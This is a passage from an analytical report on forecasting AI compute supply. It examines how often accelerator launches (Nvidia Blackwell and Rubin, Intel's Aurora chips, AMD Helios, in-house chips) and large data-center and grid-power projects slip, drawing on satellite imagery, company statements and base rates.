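Taylor affects AI compute too, though mainly Tesla's. Tesla wants the AI5 chip for cars and robots as well as data centers, so only part of Taylor's output belongs in a forecast of data-center compute. Intel's Ohio site is supposed to make chips on the company's 14A process, according to NIST's *Intel Corporation (Ohio)*, and can't add to supply before about 2030. WYSU mentions reports that SK Hynix may rent part of the site, which could make it a source of AI memory, but a forecaster should leave that out until the companies confirm a deal.

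The other fabs hardly matter for AI. Sherman makes analog chips on processes from 65nm to 130nm, and the first Kumamoto fab and Dresden serve mainly carmakers and industry. Wolfspeed's plant would have made power chips for electric cars. AI servers need some simple chips like these, but server makers can usually buy them from several suppliers, so a compute forecast doesn't need to change if one of these fabs is two years late.

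## How to check an AI accelerator's launch date

An AI accelerator can be late even when the fab and the process are ready. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's accelerators, had taped out the chips for its Rubin generation by August 2025 and began shipping them in volume about a year later. That is a good pace for an experienced designer, so a chip that hasn't taped out by December 2026 will probably add little compute before 2028.

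### From tape-out to shipment in quantity

After tape-out, the fab makes the masks and runs the first wafers. This takes three to four months because a wafer goes through more than a thousand steps. The designer then tests the first chips for faults. Engineers can work around some faults in software, but others require a redesign, called a respin.

The length of a respin depends on which layers have to change. A fab makes the transistors first and adds the wiring on top. If only the upper wiring changes, the fab can finish wafers it has set aside half-made, which takes roughly two to three months. If the transistors change too, the fab has to start with blank wafers, and the delay is closer to six months. New masks for a leading-edge chip cost tens of millions of dollars, but the lost time usually costs far more. NVIDIA took in $107.6 billion from data centers in the quarter ending in October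 2026, or more than $1 billion a day.

A packaging plant then joins the working chips to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A fault at this step can ruin both the chips and the memory. Finally, server makers build the packages into racks and test each rack with its cooling and network.

Companies announce progress at many of these steps. The table shows the time from announcement to shipment in quantity for some recent cases.

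| Announcement | What it establishes | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Taped out | The design is finished | 12 to 14 months (Rubin) |
| Samples shipped | Some chips work, at an unknown yield | about 6 months (Blackwell) |
| "Full production" | The fab is making chips for sale | about 8 months (Rubin), under 3 months (AMD's Helios) |
| First rack at a customer | A complete system works | about 6 months (Blackwell racks) |
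| Billions in revenue | Shipment in quantity has begun | none |

The table omits launch events because a company can hold one at almost any point. Nvidia unveiled its Blackwell GPUs in March 2024, about nine months before it shipped them in quantity. The term "full production" is nearly as vague. Nvidia used it for Rubin in January 2026, when customers still had most of a year to wait.

### Blackwell's lost months

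In May 2024, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told investors that Blackwell shipments would start in the second fiscal quarter and ramp up in the third, and that customers should have data centers running in the fourth. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so these quarters ended in July, October and January.

In *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*, published at the start of August, Wong (2024) relayed a report by The Information that design flaws would delay the chips. Nvidia confirmed most of this within weeks. Colette Kress, its finance chief, said that Nvidia had changed a mask to improve the yield and would begin the production ramp in the fourth fiscal quarter (The Next Platform, 2024), so the ramp had slipped by one quarter.

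Fortune (2024) nevertheless described the new date as in line with Nvidia's earlier plans, because the company had also promised shipments in the second half of 2024. Both accounts are fair, since a date can slip by three months and still fall within a promised half-year. However, the fiscal quarter in question ran almost a month into 2025.

Huang later said that the chip had worked but a design flaw had kept its yield low, and that the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*. He added that a Blackwell computer needed seven new types of chip, all ramping up production at once, so a problem with any one could delay the whole system. SemiAnalysis traced the flaw to a new kind of packaging, in which small silicon bridges connect the two halves of the GPU. The package's materials expand by different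 amounts as they heat up, which can warp it.

The racks delayed customers more than the chip did. The NVL72 was Nvidia's first rack to link 72 GPUs closely enough to work almost as one, and it needed thousands of cables and liquid cooling. Suppliers struggled with overheating, leaks and faulty connections. Dell delivered a first rack to CoreWeave in November 2024, but the largest cloud companies didn't install the racks in quantity until the spring of 2025, about five months after the date Huang had given for data centers to be up and running.

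Shipments then recovered fast. Kress had expected "several billion dollars" of Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025, but Nvidia took in $11 billion, then about $24 billion the next quarter. Suppliers had probably kept making other parts during the delay, so they could assemble systems quickly once the new GPUs arrived.

Revenue is also a useful check on claims about the ramp. In May 2025 Kress said that the major cloud companies were each installing nearly 1,000 racks a week. At about $3 million a rack, a single company would be spending about $39 billion a quarter, as much as Nvidia's entire data-center revenue at the time. In August she gave roughly 1,000 a week as Nvidia's total output, which is much more plausible.

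### Rubin on time, its successor in doubt

In March 2025 Nvidia promised Rubin for the second half of 2026, a larger version called Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027, and Feynman for 2028.

Nvidia's Rubin GPUs arrived on time. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia sold $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems, which pair the GPUs with its own Vera processors, in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. That matched the company's forecast, which Tom's Hardware covered in *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, and was nearly twice Blackwell's sales in its first quarter on the market. Rubin kept Blackwell's basic rack design, called Oberon, so server makers had much less to learn than they had with Blackwell.

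The ramp may still be a little slower than planned. The bank Nomura cut its estimate of the 2026 supply of Rubin chips by 19 percent, from 2.02 million to 1.63 million, according to *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%* (杨, 2026). Nomura blamed shortages of memory and other parts, as well as the changeover between products, and expected some racks due at the end of 2026 to ship in early 2027.

Rubin Ultra's launch date is in more doubt. Nvidia designed a new 144-GPU rack for it, called Kyber, which Huang showed on stage in March 2026. In July SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped by more than a year, to 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). The problem was the midplane, a large circuit board that the computing and switching units plug into from opposite sides. 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* describes a 78-layer board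 made by pressing three 26-layer boards together. Without the midplane, the rack would need more than 20,000 cables.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had canceled its fallback design, which placed two existing racks back to back, because cloud companies found the layout awkward and hard to maintain.

Li (2026) reported in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* that Nvidia denied the delay. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that a few days later the company called its roadmap intact and Huang promised huge quantities of Vera Rubin without addressing the Kyber reports. Kress, by then also interim chief executive, repeated in November that the roadmap was on track. These statements could all be true if Rubin Ultra chips come out in 2027 in the old racks. A forecaster should therefore leave Kyber out of 2027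 unless a named customer is running a Kyber rack by the middle of that year.

The chip may also do less than Nvidia promised. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had dropped the version with four compute dies (the separate pieces of silicon in a package), leaving one with two dies and about half the performance. Schilling, in *Probleme beim Packaging*, attributes the decision to packaging problems. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, reports that in August Nvidia was also testing versions with much less memory because of a shortage. A forecaster who checked only the name and the date would miss these changes. Halving the dies in each package doesn't necessarily halve total compute, because if the supply of dies is the limit, Nvidia can spread the same number over twice as many packages.

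Rack names can also mislead. In 2025 Nvidia called the ordinary Rubin rack NVL144, counting the two dies in each of its 72 GPUs separately. It later renamed that rack NVL72 and now uses NVL144 for the Kyber rack. Someone who reads that "NVL144" has slipped to 2028 and looks it up in the 2025 roadmap will wrongly conclude that Rubin is two years late.

### Aurora and Intel's canceled chips

Intel's accelerators slipped much further. In April 2015 the US Department of Energy announced Aurora, a supercomputer for Argonne National Laboratory, with Intel as the main contractor.

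| When | Planned chip | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Knights Hill, on Intel's 10nm | 2018 |
| 2017 | a new design, not yet public | 2021 |
| 2019 | Ponte Vecchio, on Intel's 7nm | 2021 |
| October 2021 | Ponte Vecchio, partly made by TSMC | 2022 |

Intel finished installing Aurora's hardware in June 2023. The machine passed one exaflop, a billion billion calculations per second, in May 2024, and Argonne opened it to researchers in January 2025. That was 6.5 years after the first date, a slip ratio of about 3, and 3.5 years after the 2021 date. The 6.5-year figure slightly overstates the delay, because the finished machine was more than five times as powerful as the one planned in 2015. But the 19 months between installation and opening were still much longer than a forecaster would normally allow for bringing a cluster into service.

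Both chips depended on processes that were also late, but Ponte Vecchio would have been difficult anyway. It combined 47 active tiles, or small chips, in one package. If a plant attaches each tile correctly 99 percent of the time, only 62 percent of the packages will work (0.99⁴⁷).

Its successors never reached the market. Intel announced Rialto Bridge in 2022, with samples due in 2023, and canceled it in March 2023. At the same time, it postponed the next design, Falcon Shores, from 2024 to 2025 and dropped its main selling point, the combination of a processor and a GPU in one package. In January 2025, Intel decided to use Falcon Shores only as an internal test chip. By then it had few accelerator customers who would have objected to a cancellation.

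Gaudi 3, from a separate line of Intel accelerators, launched roughly on schedule in 2024 but missed Intel's modest sales target of $500 million for the year. A chip that launches on time but has few buyers adds almost nothing to compute either.

### AMD's record

AMD has mostly kept its dates. It promised the MI300X for the second half of 2023 and launched it that December. It shipped the MI325X in late 2024 as planned, but with 256 gigabytes of memory instead of 288, and server makers didn't offer complete systems until early 2025. It then brought the MI350 series forward from the second half of 2025 to the middle of the year.

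The launch date of Helios, a rack with 72 of AMD's MI455X GPUs, was harder to check. AMD had promised Helios for the second half of 2026. In February 2026 SemiAnalysis predicted that manufacturing delays would keep customers from using the racks for real work until the second quarter of 2027. AMD denied this. In July AMD announced that Helios was in full production and would ship by the end of the third quarter (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026). In November Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said that volume deliveries of the GPU had begun in the third quarter and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were running their first racks (杨, *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*, 2026).

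She expected the larger ramp in the fourth quarter, so SemiAnalysis may still be partly right about quantity. It seems to have been too pessimistic about first use, which is a reason to treat its Kyber report as likely rather than settled. Memory may constrain AMD too. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) describes a new version of the GPU with less memory.

AMD's dates matter less than Nvidia's for total compute. AMD's data-center revenue, including server processors, was $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about a thirteenth of Nvidia's. Judged by revenue, a one-quarter slip at AMD reduces total compute by about as much as a one-week slip at Nvidia.

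### Chips that cloud companies and AI labs design for themselves

Google and Amazon have met their recent dates. In May 2024 Google promised its Trillium TPU for later that year, and cloud customers could use it by December. In 2025 Google promised Trillium's successor, Ironwood, for later that year and again made it available on time. Amazon's Trainium2 and Trainium3 became available in December 2024 and December 2025, each in the year Amazon had promised.

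Both companies had years of practice by then. Google has used TPUs since 2015. Amazon promised its original Trainium for 2021 and didn't make it generally available until October 2022.

Microsoft planned to mass-produce its second AI chip, Maia 200, in 2025 but only introduced it in January 2026. The Information blamed late design changes and staff turnover. Volume production of Tesla's AI5 chip has slipped further, from late 2025 to 2027.

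Meta abandoned an early inference chip in 2022 after a small trial and ordered Nvidia GPUs. It then developed less ambitious chips for ranking posts and ads. Tesla revealed its Dojo training computer in 2021 and planned to have a full cluster running in early 2022, but production started only in July 2023. In 2025 Elon Musk disbanded the team, and Tesla relied on Nvidia for training. He has since talked of reviving the project.

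OpenAI is designing a chip with Broadcom, which also helps Google with its TPUs. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom promised to start installing racks in the second half of 2026 and to reach 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029. Broadcom's experience makes a delay less likely than for most companies' first chips. But a few racks in 2026 would be weak evidence that they will reach 10 gigawatts on time, because that depends on many more chips and on sites to put them in.

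### A base rate for accelerators

The table counts ten products from established suppliers: Blackwell, Rubin, the four AMD generations, and two each from Google and Amazon. It counts seven from newcomers: Ponte Vecchio, Rialto Bridge, Falcon Shores, Meta's abandoned chip, Dojo, the original Trainium and Maia 200. Intel counts as a newcomer because it had little recent experience with large data-center GPUs. AI5 is left out because Tesla had already made several generations of chips for its cars.

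| Group | On time | Late | Dropped | Allowance for a new promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established suppliers | 8 of 10 | 2, by 3 to 5 months | none | 3 months, or 6 with a new rack design |
| Newcomers | none of 7 | 3, by 7 to 18 months | 4 | 12 months, and even odds of no chip in quantity |

"On time" here means customers could get the product within the promised period. Blackwell counts as late because its racks were late. Most established suppliers delivered near the end of the period, and the three-month allowance mainly covers the ramp that follows.

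The newcomers' record probably looks worse than it should, because failures get reported and some successes never had a public date. Google designed, built and installed its first TPU in about 15 months, but didn't reveal it until 2016. But companies can also cancel secret projects without anyone noticing. If Nvidia has dropped the four-die Rubin Ultra, that would be the first cancellation among the established suppliers.

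### When buyers take the older chip

When a new accelerator is late, its buyers can often take more of the old one. In the quarter that ended in October 2024, when Blackwell should have been ramping up, Nvidia's data-center revenue still rose to $30.8 billion, from $26.3 billion the quarter before. Data Center Dynamics reported that Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, had told analysts to expect more shipments of Hopper, the previous generation.

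Suppose the new chip does r times the work of the old one, and buyers take the same number of old chips for one quarter. The share of that quarter's planned additions they lose is

L = 1 − 1/r

For r = 2.5, the loss is 60 percent, but the effect on the installed stock is much smaller. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and plans to add 20 in the quarter. It adds 8 instead and ends with 108 units, 10 percent below the planned 120. If later additions go as planned, the stock stays 12 units short. With planned growth of 20 percent a quarter, the planned stock a year later is 249 units, so the shortfall is then about 5 percent. The stock is seven to eight weeks behind plan at first and three to four weeks behind a year later.

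Even the 60 percent figure holds only if every planned order was for the new chip. In its first quarter, Rubin brought in about 19 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue. If new chips are 20 percent of the planned units and each does 2.5 times the work of an old chip, the plan delivers an average of 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 times the work of an old chip per unit. Replacing all the new chips with old ones loses 0.3 of that 1.3, or 23 percent.

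The loss also depends on what limits the buyer. In a common 16-bit number format, a Blackwell GPU in an NVL72 rack does about 2.5 times as many calculations per second as a Hopper H100. But it draws about 1,200 watts, compared with the H100's 700, and it contains two dies, each about the size of the H100's single die.

| What is scarce | Blackwell's advantage over the H100 | Loss if the H100 fills the gap |
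|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2.5 | 60% |
| Power | 2.5 / 1.7, or about 1.5 | 32% |
| Silicon | 2.5 / 2, or 1.25 | 20% |

The last row applies only if Nvidia learns of the slip early enough to order different wafers, which take months to make. If it discovers the delay at the rack stage, it will already have finished Blackwell chips and no time to make extra Hoppers.

Nomura's forecast for 2026 implies this kind of replacement. Nomura cut its Rubin forecast by 390,000 chips, enough to fill about 5,400 racks of 72, but it lowered its forecast for all of Nvidia's NVL72 racks by only 2,000, from 62,000 to 60,000. If most Rubin chips go into such racks, Blackwell probably makes up most of the difference. Nomura also raised its 2027 forecast from 66,000 racks to 75,000.

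Some buyers will wait instead, especially if they are short of power. If a hall full of H100s would do 68 percent as much work as one full of Blackwells, and Blackwell is three months late, the H100s stay ahead in total work for about the first nine months (3 / 0.32). After that, the buyer who waited is ahead, unless the other buyer replaces the H100s. An AI lab in a hurry to train its next model may reasonably buy the H100s anyway, while a cloud company that expects to keep its chips for five years has good reason to leave the hall empty for three months.

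## How to check an AI data center's completion date

Accelerators that arrive on time still need a data center with power and cooling. Builders can put up the shell in about half a year, but the computers inside may not run for most of another year. The power and cooling equipment around the building is therefore a better guide to the completion date than the building itself.

### From empty land to running computers

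Outsiders can see little of a project's first stage, when the developer secures land, power and permits. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) warn that more than four years can pass between buying the land and delivering the data center. Permits are worth looking up because many local governments publish them online. In Texas, a state agency lists an expected completion date for each building. A site that already has its permits is also safer from rule changes. When Texas put a moratorium on data-center approvals in 2026, Industrial Info Resources expected little effect on sites already under construction (*Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*).

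Crews then clear the ground, pour foundations, raise a steel frame and add the walls and roof. This goes quickly because the work is repetitive, many crews can work at the same time, and factories can cast wall panels in advance.

Crews next install the transformers, switchgear, backup generators, pumps, and the chillers that cool water for the computers. Most of the critical items take more than a year to arrive, so a developer has to order them long before the shell is up. Installing them takes electricians and pipe fitters, who are in short supply. The work also has to follow a certain order, since a chiller can't run until it has both pipes and power.

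During commissioning, engineers test all this equipment, first one machine at a time and then together. They use electric heaters to imitate the computers' load, and cut the power to see whether the backup takes over. One faulty breaker can stop a test, and the crew has to repair it and start again. Finally, technicians install the racks and connect them into a network.

The first building at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation, 10 of them after the shell was finished. Its developer, Crusoe, began clearing land around the start of June 2024 and finished the shell six months later, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data-center projects. Oracle, which owns the computers, started delivering racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the building was fully running in late September.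 The fourth building had a roof by September 2025 and was running about eight months later, in late May 2026. Epoch AI's usual allowance of 150 days from roof to operation was too short for both buildings.

### What satellite images can show

Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for, because the computers can't run without it and it usually stands outdoors. From above, a chiller is a rectangular box with fans on top. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of one unit from the number and size of its fans, and then calculates

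IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies rather than computers. At xAI's Colossus 2 site, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in September 2025 and concluded that they could support about 200 megawatts, or 1.65 megawatts each. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, which for an estimate of 100 megawatts is a range of roughly 70 to 140.

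Missing chillers show that a building is unfinished more reliably than a full set shows that it is running. A building with half its chillers can run only about half its computers, whatever its developer has announced. A building with all of them may still be in testing, so analysts also look for smaller clues. In March 2026, two more Abilene buildings looked complete, but Epoch AI noticed fewer cars parked beside them than beside the two already running, and took this as a sign that they were still starting up.

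Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so this method doesn't work on them.

### Nebius in New Jersey and Core Scientific in Denton

DataOne, a developer with no earlier data centers in the United States, is building a 300-megawatt campus in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025 it aimed to deliver the first 50-megawatt building in four months. Its calendar targets allowed slightly more time, with 25 megawatts due by July, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year.

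The shell went up fast because it used precast and prefabricated parts. Then several suppliers delivered late, which stretched four months to six, according to a LinkedIn post by an executive on the project. In September the executive announced that delivery was imminent, but satellite images showed only enough chillers for half the building going onto the roof. DataOne delivered the first 25 megawatts around October. On December 15 workers were still installing the second batch of chillers, so the site had about 25 megawatts energized two weeks before it was supposed to have 100. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the full 50 megawatts were ready in January or February 2026.

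That is 10 to 11 months after the announcement, which gives a slip ratio of 1.7 to 1.8 against the September target and at least 2.5 against the four-month target. The building was only four or five months late, but the site ended the year with a quarter of its promised capacity because DataOne had promised to expand so quickly. The promised schedule was more unusual than the delay, since 10 to 11 months is still fast for a data center.

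Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner converting its sites for AI, had more ordinary problems at its campus in Denton, Texas. In late 2024 it planned to start handing over powered space to CoreWeave by the middle of 2025, at Denton and elsewhere. A few months later it decided to expand Denton by 70 megawatts, reported permitting problems, and had to redesign the infrastructure for Nvidia's Blackwell racks. It then aimed to deliver 250 megawatts to CoreWeave by the end of 2025. That summer it blamed weather and construction for further delays. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer also contributed. They argue that an experienced developer would probably have allowed for such problems in its schedule.

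A satellite image from October 29, 2025 showed that several Denton buildings had no chillers. Buildings at Abilene have taken three or four months to start running after their chillers were in place. Core Scientific had only two months left, so it had no realistic chance of meeting its target. In November, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year because a developer was behind schedule.

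### OpenAI's sites in Texas

In March 2025 Crusoe expected to energize the first two of Abilene's eight buildings in the first half of the year and the other six in mid-2026. Racks arrived in June, which suggests that Crusoe came close to the first date. In September it announced that the first phase was live, 12 months after vertical construction began. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* calls this the fastest build Cleanview has measured. But Epoch AI estimates that the second building wasn't fully running until late December.

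The third and fourth buildings were due in March 2026, according to their building permits. On April 17, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted both as running, for a total of 0.6 gigawatts of facility power. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, only two buildings' worth. Epoch AI now estimates that the third and fourth buildings started running in late May, but Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, wrote in June that they still weren't online.

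On September 10, 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November 1, which would bring the campus to 824 megawatts. It based that date on the pace of an earlier building, and Oracle gave no date for the last two. If the estimate is right, the full campus was about four months late. Part of that delay may be the time between energizing a building and filling it with working computers.

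Problems with power and cooling equipment also took Abilene's finished buildings offline for days at a time during the site's first winter, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites.

Two newer campuses are much further from completion. Vantage is building ten data centers in Shackelford County, near Abilene, totaling 1.4 gigawatts of IT power. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is building a site in Milam County, where OpenAI (2026) announced a 1.2-gigawatt lease in January. The Milam figure is for facility power, which would be about 2 gigawatts at Shackelford.

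In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that SynMax, a firm that checks satellite images against permits, public statements and interviews, had doubts about both sites. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* summarizes the findings. At Shackelford, SynMax saw six cleared plots and signs of construction on only one. It thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. At Milam it also saw only one building under construction.

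The companies denied any delay. OpenAI said its build-out was "on schedule", Oracle said every site it was developing for OpenAI was on time, and SB Energy said Milam was on pace to be one of the fastest data centers of its kind.

Part of the disagreement is about which date to use. Tom's Hardware describes the entire Shackelford campus as due in the second half of 2026, but Vantage had given late 2026 only as the date for handing the first building over to the tenant. State filings list a construction completion date of February 15, 2027 for that building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. SynMax's estimate of 2027 therefore looks right, though the handover would be only a couple of months late. SynMax may also have underestimated progress at the site, since Epoch AI's image from mid-April shows steel going up on three buildings.

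A compute forecast needs the date when the computers start running, which comes after the handover. Epoch AI adds six months for commissioning and installation, which puts the first Shackelford computers in August 2027 and the last in November 2028. At Milam, filings listed October 2026 as the delivery date for the first building, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects the full site for the end of 2028. Neither campus had any computers running in July 2026. A forecaster should count nothing from either for 2026 and only a small part of their capacity for 2027.

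### Colossus and New Carlisle

xAI's 122 days for its first Colossus cluster in Memphis is probably accurate. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024, and counts the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs in operation by September 2, which is 131 days. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* writes that the cluster came online in July, but Epoch AI's figures show only a quarter of those chips running even in mid-August.

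xAI was this fast mainly because it moved into an empty Electrolux factory, so it had no shell to build. The cluster was also small by current standards, at 139 megawatts of IT power. xAI did some of the work later. In the autumn of 2025 it removed air-cooled chillers while adding permanent cooling towers, and Epoch AI estimates that the site had about a quarter less compute for several weeks.

xAI bought a warehouse for Colossus 2 in March 2025. Six months later, Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported 200 megawatts of capacity operating, citing SemiAnalysis. The chillers for 200 megawatts were on site in early September, but some of the gas turbines meant to power the site weren't fully connected. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first working cluster to mid-October, less than eight months after crews began clearing land next to the warehouse.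 The site grew to 490 megawatts of IT power by April 2026 and 946 by mid-June.

Amazon built its New Carlisle campus in Indiana for Anthropic on farmland. How long construction appears to have taken depends a lot on the starting date. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) counts from September 2024 and says that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts from the first land clearing, in February 2024, and estimates that those buildings were running in June 2025, after 16 months. Amazon's official opening, in October 2025, came 23 months after the land agreement of November 2023.

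It is less certain how much of New Carlisle is running now. Epoch AI estimates that nine more buildings started up between December 2025 and March 2026 and another two by October, for a total of 1,037 megawatts of IT power. It inferred this mostly from when the roofs were finished and from the equipment outside. Cleanview, also using satellite images, concluded that in March 2026 the campus became the first data center to pass a gigawatt.

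Amazon's account is quite different. In November 2026 its cloud division, AWS, said that eight of those nine buildings would come online within weeks and the ninth in early 2027, according to Baxtel's *Amazon*, a page in a data-center directory. The last two were due to follow in the first half of 2027. Only the original seven were running, and Epoch AI puts their capacity at 398 megawatts.

AWS has no obvious reason to understate its capacity, so it is better to use its account. The finished buildings may have been waiting for chips, power or final tests, which would be hard to see from above. If AWS is right, the first data center to reach a gigawatt was Colossus 2, not New Carlisle.

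### How long a gigawatt takes

In Epoch AI's examples, the median time from land clearing to a gigawatt of facility power is 2 to 2.5 years, with a range of about 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which took about 16 months.

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would reach a gigawatt. The table compares those forecasts with what happened. The months in brackets are counted from the start of land clearing.

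| Site | First building or cluster running | Forecast for 1 GW | Reached 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | June 2025 (16) | January 2026 | March 2026 by satellite (25), or about the end of 2026 by AWS's account (34) |
| Colossus 2 | October 2025 (8) | February 2026 | by mid-June 2026 (16) |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | — | March 2026 | not by November 2026 |
| Meta Prometheus | — | May 2026 | not by November 2026 |
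| Abilene | September 2025 (16) | July 2026 | about November 2026, estimated (29) |

The entries for Meta and Microsoft follow from Epoch AI's current figures. Meta's Prometheus has 676 megawatts of IT power, or 0.8 to 0.9 gigawatts with overhead, and Microsoft's Fayetteville site ranks below it. Epoch AI had called Fayetteville a borderline case from the start.

All five sites missed Epoch AI's forecast, although Epoch AI had no stake in them and was forecasting only two to eight months ahead for projects well under way. The median slip was about four months, or more than five if AWS is right about New Carlisle. Epoch AI seems to have learned from this. Its base rate implies that Milam will reach a gigawatt around the start of 2028, but it forecast the end of that year because it considers delays more likely than speedups.

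### A checklist for a promised date

A forecaster can start with the last step an outsider can confirm. The table shows how long after that step computers began running in a single building.

| Last confirmed step | Time left | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement only | at least 2 years, possibly over 4 | SemiAnalysis's timelines |
| Land clearing | 16 months, or 8 in an existing building | Abilene, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 |
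| Roof complete | 8 to 10 months | Abilene |
| Chillers in place | 1 to 4 months | DataOne, Abilene |
| First racks delivered | about 3 months | Abilene |

Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past the announcement stage when it has at least two of secured land, a definite source of power and approved permits, and preferably all three. This test would have ruled out some prominent projects. For example, Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus called Data City and planned to open 300 megawatts of it in 2026, but satellite images from June 2026 showed no work on the site.

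CloudBurst's campus in San Marcos, Texas, is a more serious project, but its completion date is still too early. In February 2025 the company promised the first 50 of an eventual 1,200 megawatts by the third quarter of 2026. It later moved the date to the fourth quarter. In June 2026 it had county approval and had broken ground, but had not started building the shell. Even at the record pace of Abilene's first phase, which took 12 months from vertical construction to operation, the campus couldn't open before mid-2027. Some outside estimates had counted all 1,200 megawatts as due in 2026.

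Equipment orders are the next thing to check. If a developer promises to open within a year but hasn't ordered its transformers and switchgear, the date isn't credible. Suppliers quote three to five years for one transformer part, a kind of bushing, and a large transformer can't ship without it. Manufacturers often want a deposit to hold a place in the queue, so a paid order is also evidence that the developer has money.

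The developer's experience matters, but less than one might expect. DataOne and Core Scientific were new to this kind of work and were late, but Crusoe had never built a large data center before Abilene, nor had xAI before Colossus. For a newcomer's first building, it is reasonable to multiply the promised time by about 1.75, the ratio at DataOne. Once the developer has finished a building, its actual pace on that site is a better guide, though later buildings may not be faster. Crusoe's third and fourth took about as long as its first.

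Finally, a forecaster should compare the company's claims with recent images, and usually use whichever implies less capacity. In September 2025, an executive called delivery at DataOne imminent, but images correctly indicated that it was not. At Abilene in April 2026 and New Carlisle that November, the companies reported less capacity than analysts had inferred from images.

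## How to check when the power will arrive

A data center can be finished before it has power, because the grid usually takes longer to prepare than the building. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives 18 to 36 months for typical construction and 5 to 10 years for the grid operator's part. Many developers now generate their own power to avoid that wait, but they depend on air permits, gas pipelines and equipment makers instead.

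### From request to energization

A developer first asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts at a given site by a given date. The utility, often with the regional grid operator, then studies whether the nearby lines and substations can carry the load. Planners usually compare the spare capacity with the most the site could draw during the year's peak demand. If there isn't enough capacity, they work out which upgrades would provide it.

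Next, the two sides sign an agreement that covers the upgrades, who pays for them and when the power will arrive. The utility orders transformers, secures land and permits for any new line, and builds the upgrades. Engineers then test the equipment and energize the site. Utilities often deliver power in stages, so an agreement for a gigawatt may provide only 100 or 200 megawatts in the first year.

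The signed agreement is the document to look for, ideally one with a firm date and a schedule for each stage. A completed study only shows what someone would have to build. Utility Dive quotes an industry source saying that a site with good land and fiber connections still stalls if the utility can't commit to a firm date. Later, satellite images can show whether the substation has its transformers and whether a line reaches it.

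Song and colleagues compare how long the whole process takes, from planning to connection, in the main data-center regions.

| Region | Lead time | Operating capacity | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 10 years | 0.9 GW | 0.3 GW |
| Tokyo | 10 years | 1.2 GW | 1.7 GW |
| Frankfurt | 7 years | 0.8 GW | 1.2 GW |
| London | 7 years | 1.3 GW | 1.3 GW |
| Virginia | 7 years | 11.3 GW | 37.5 GW |
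| Atlanta | 5 years | 1.8 GW | 10 GW |
| Singapore | 4 years | 1 GW | 0.2 GW |
| Sydney | 3 years | 0.8 GW | 1.1 GW |
| Dallas | 2.5 years | 1.8 GW | 10 GW |
| Mumbai | 2 years | 0.8 GW | 1 GW |

At this pace, a project that entered planning in December 2026 would get grid power in mid-2029 in Dallas and at the end of 2033 in Virginia. Almost all the grid power that data centers will gain in 2027 and 2028 therefore comes from requests that developers made years ago. The regional wait is a reasonable default for a site that has only applied for power, but a date that the utility has signed for is a better starting point.

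### The queue for power plants and the queue for large users

The wait of four years or more that news reports often give for a grid connection is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's figure for power plants. It covers the time between a plant's request to connect and the start of its commercial operation. Most of the projects in that queue are solar farms, wind farms and batteries. Data centers apply through a separate process, usually run by the local utility, and no equally long national record exists for them. Four years may be about right for a data center in some places, but the wait is shorter in Dallas and longer in Virginia.

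The two queues affect each other. If new power plants are late, a region has less electricity to offer large users. A data center that builds its own plant may have to go through both queues if it also wants to sell power to the grid, while a campus with no grid connection avoids both.

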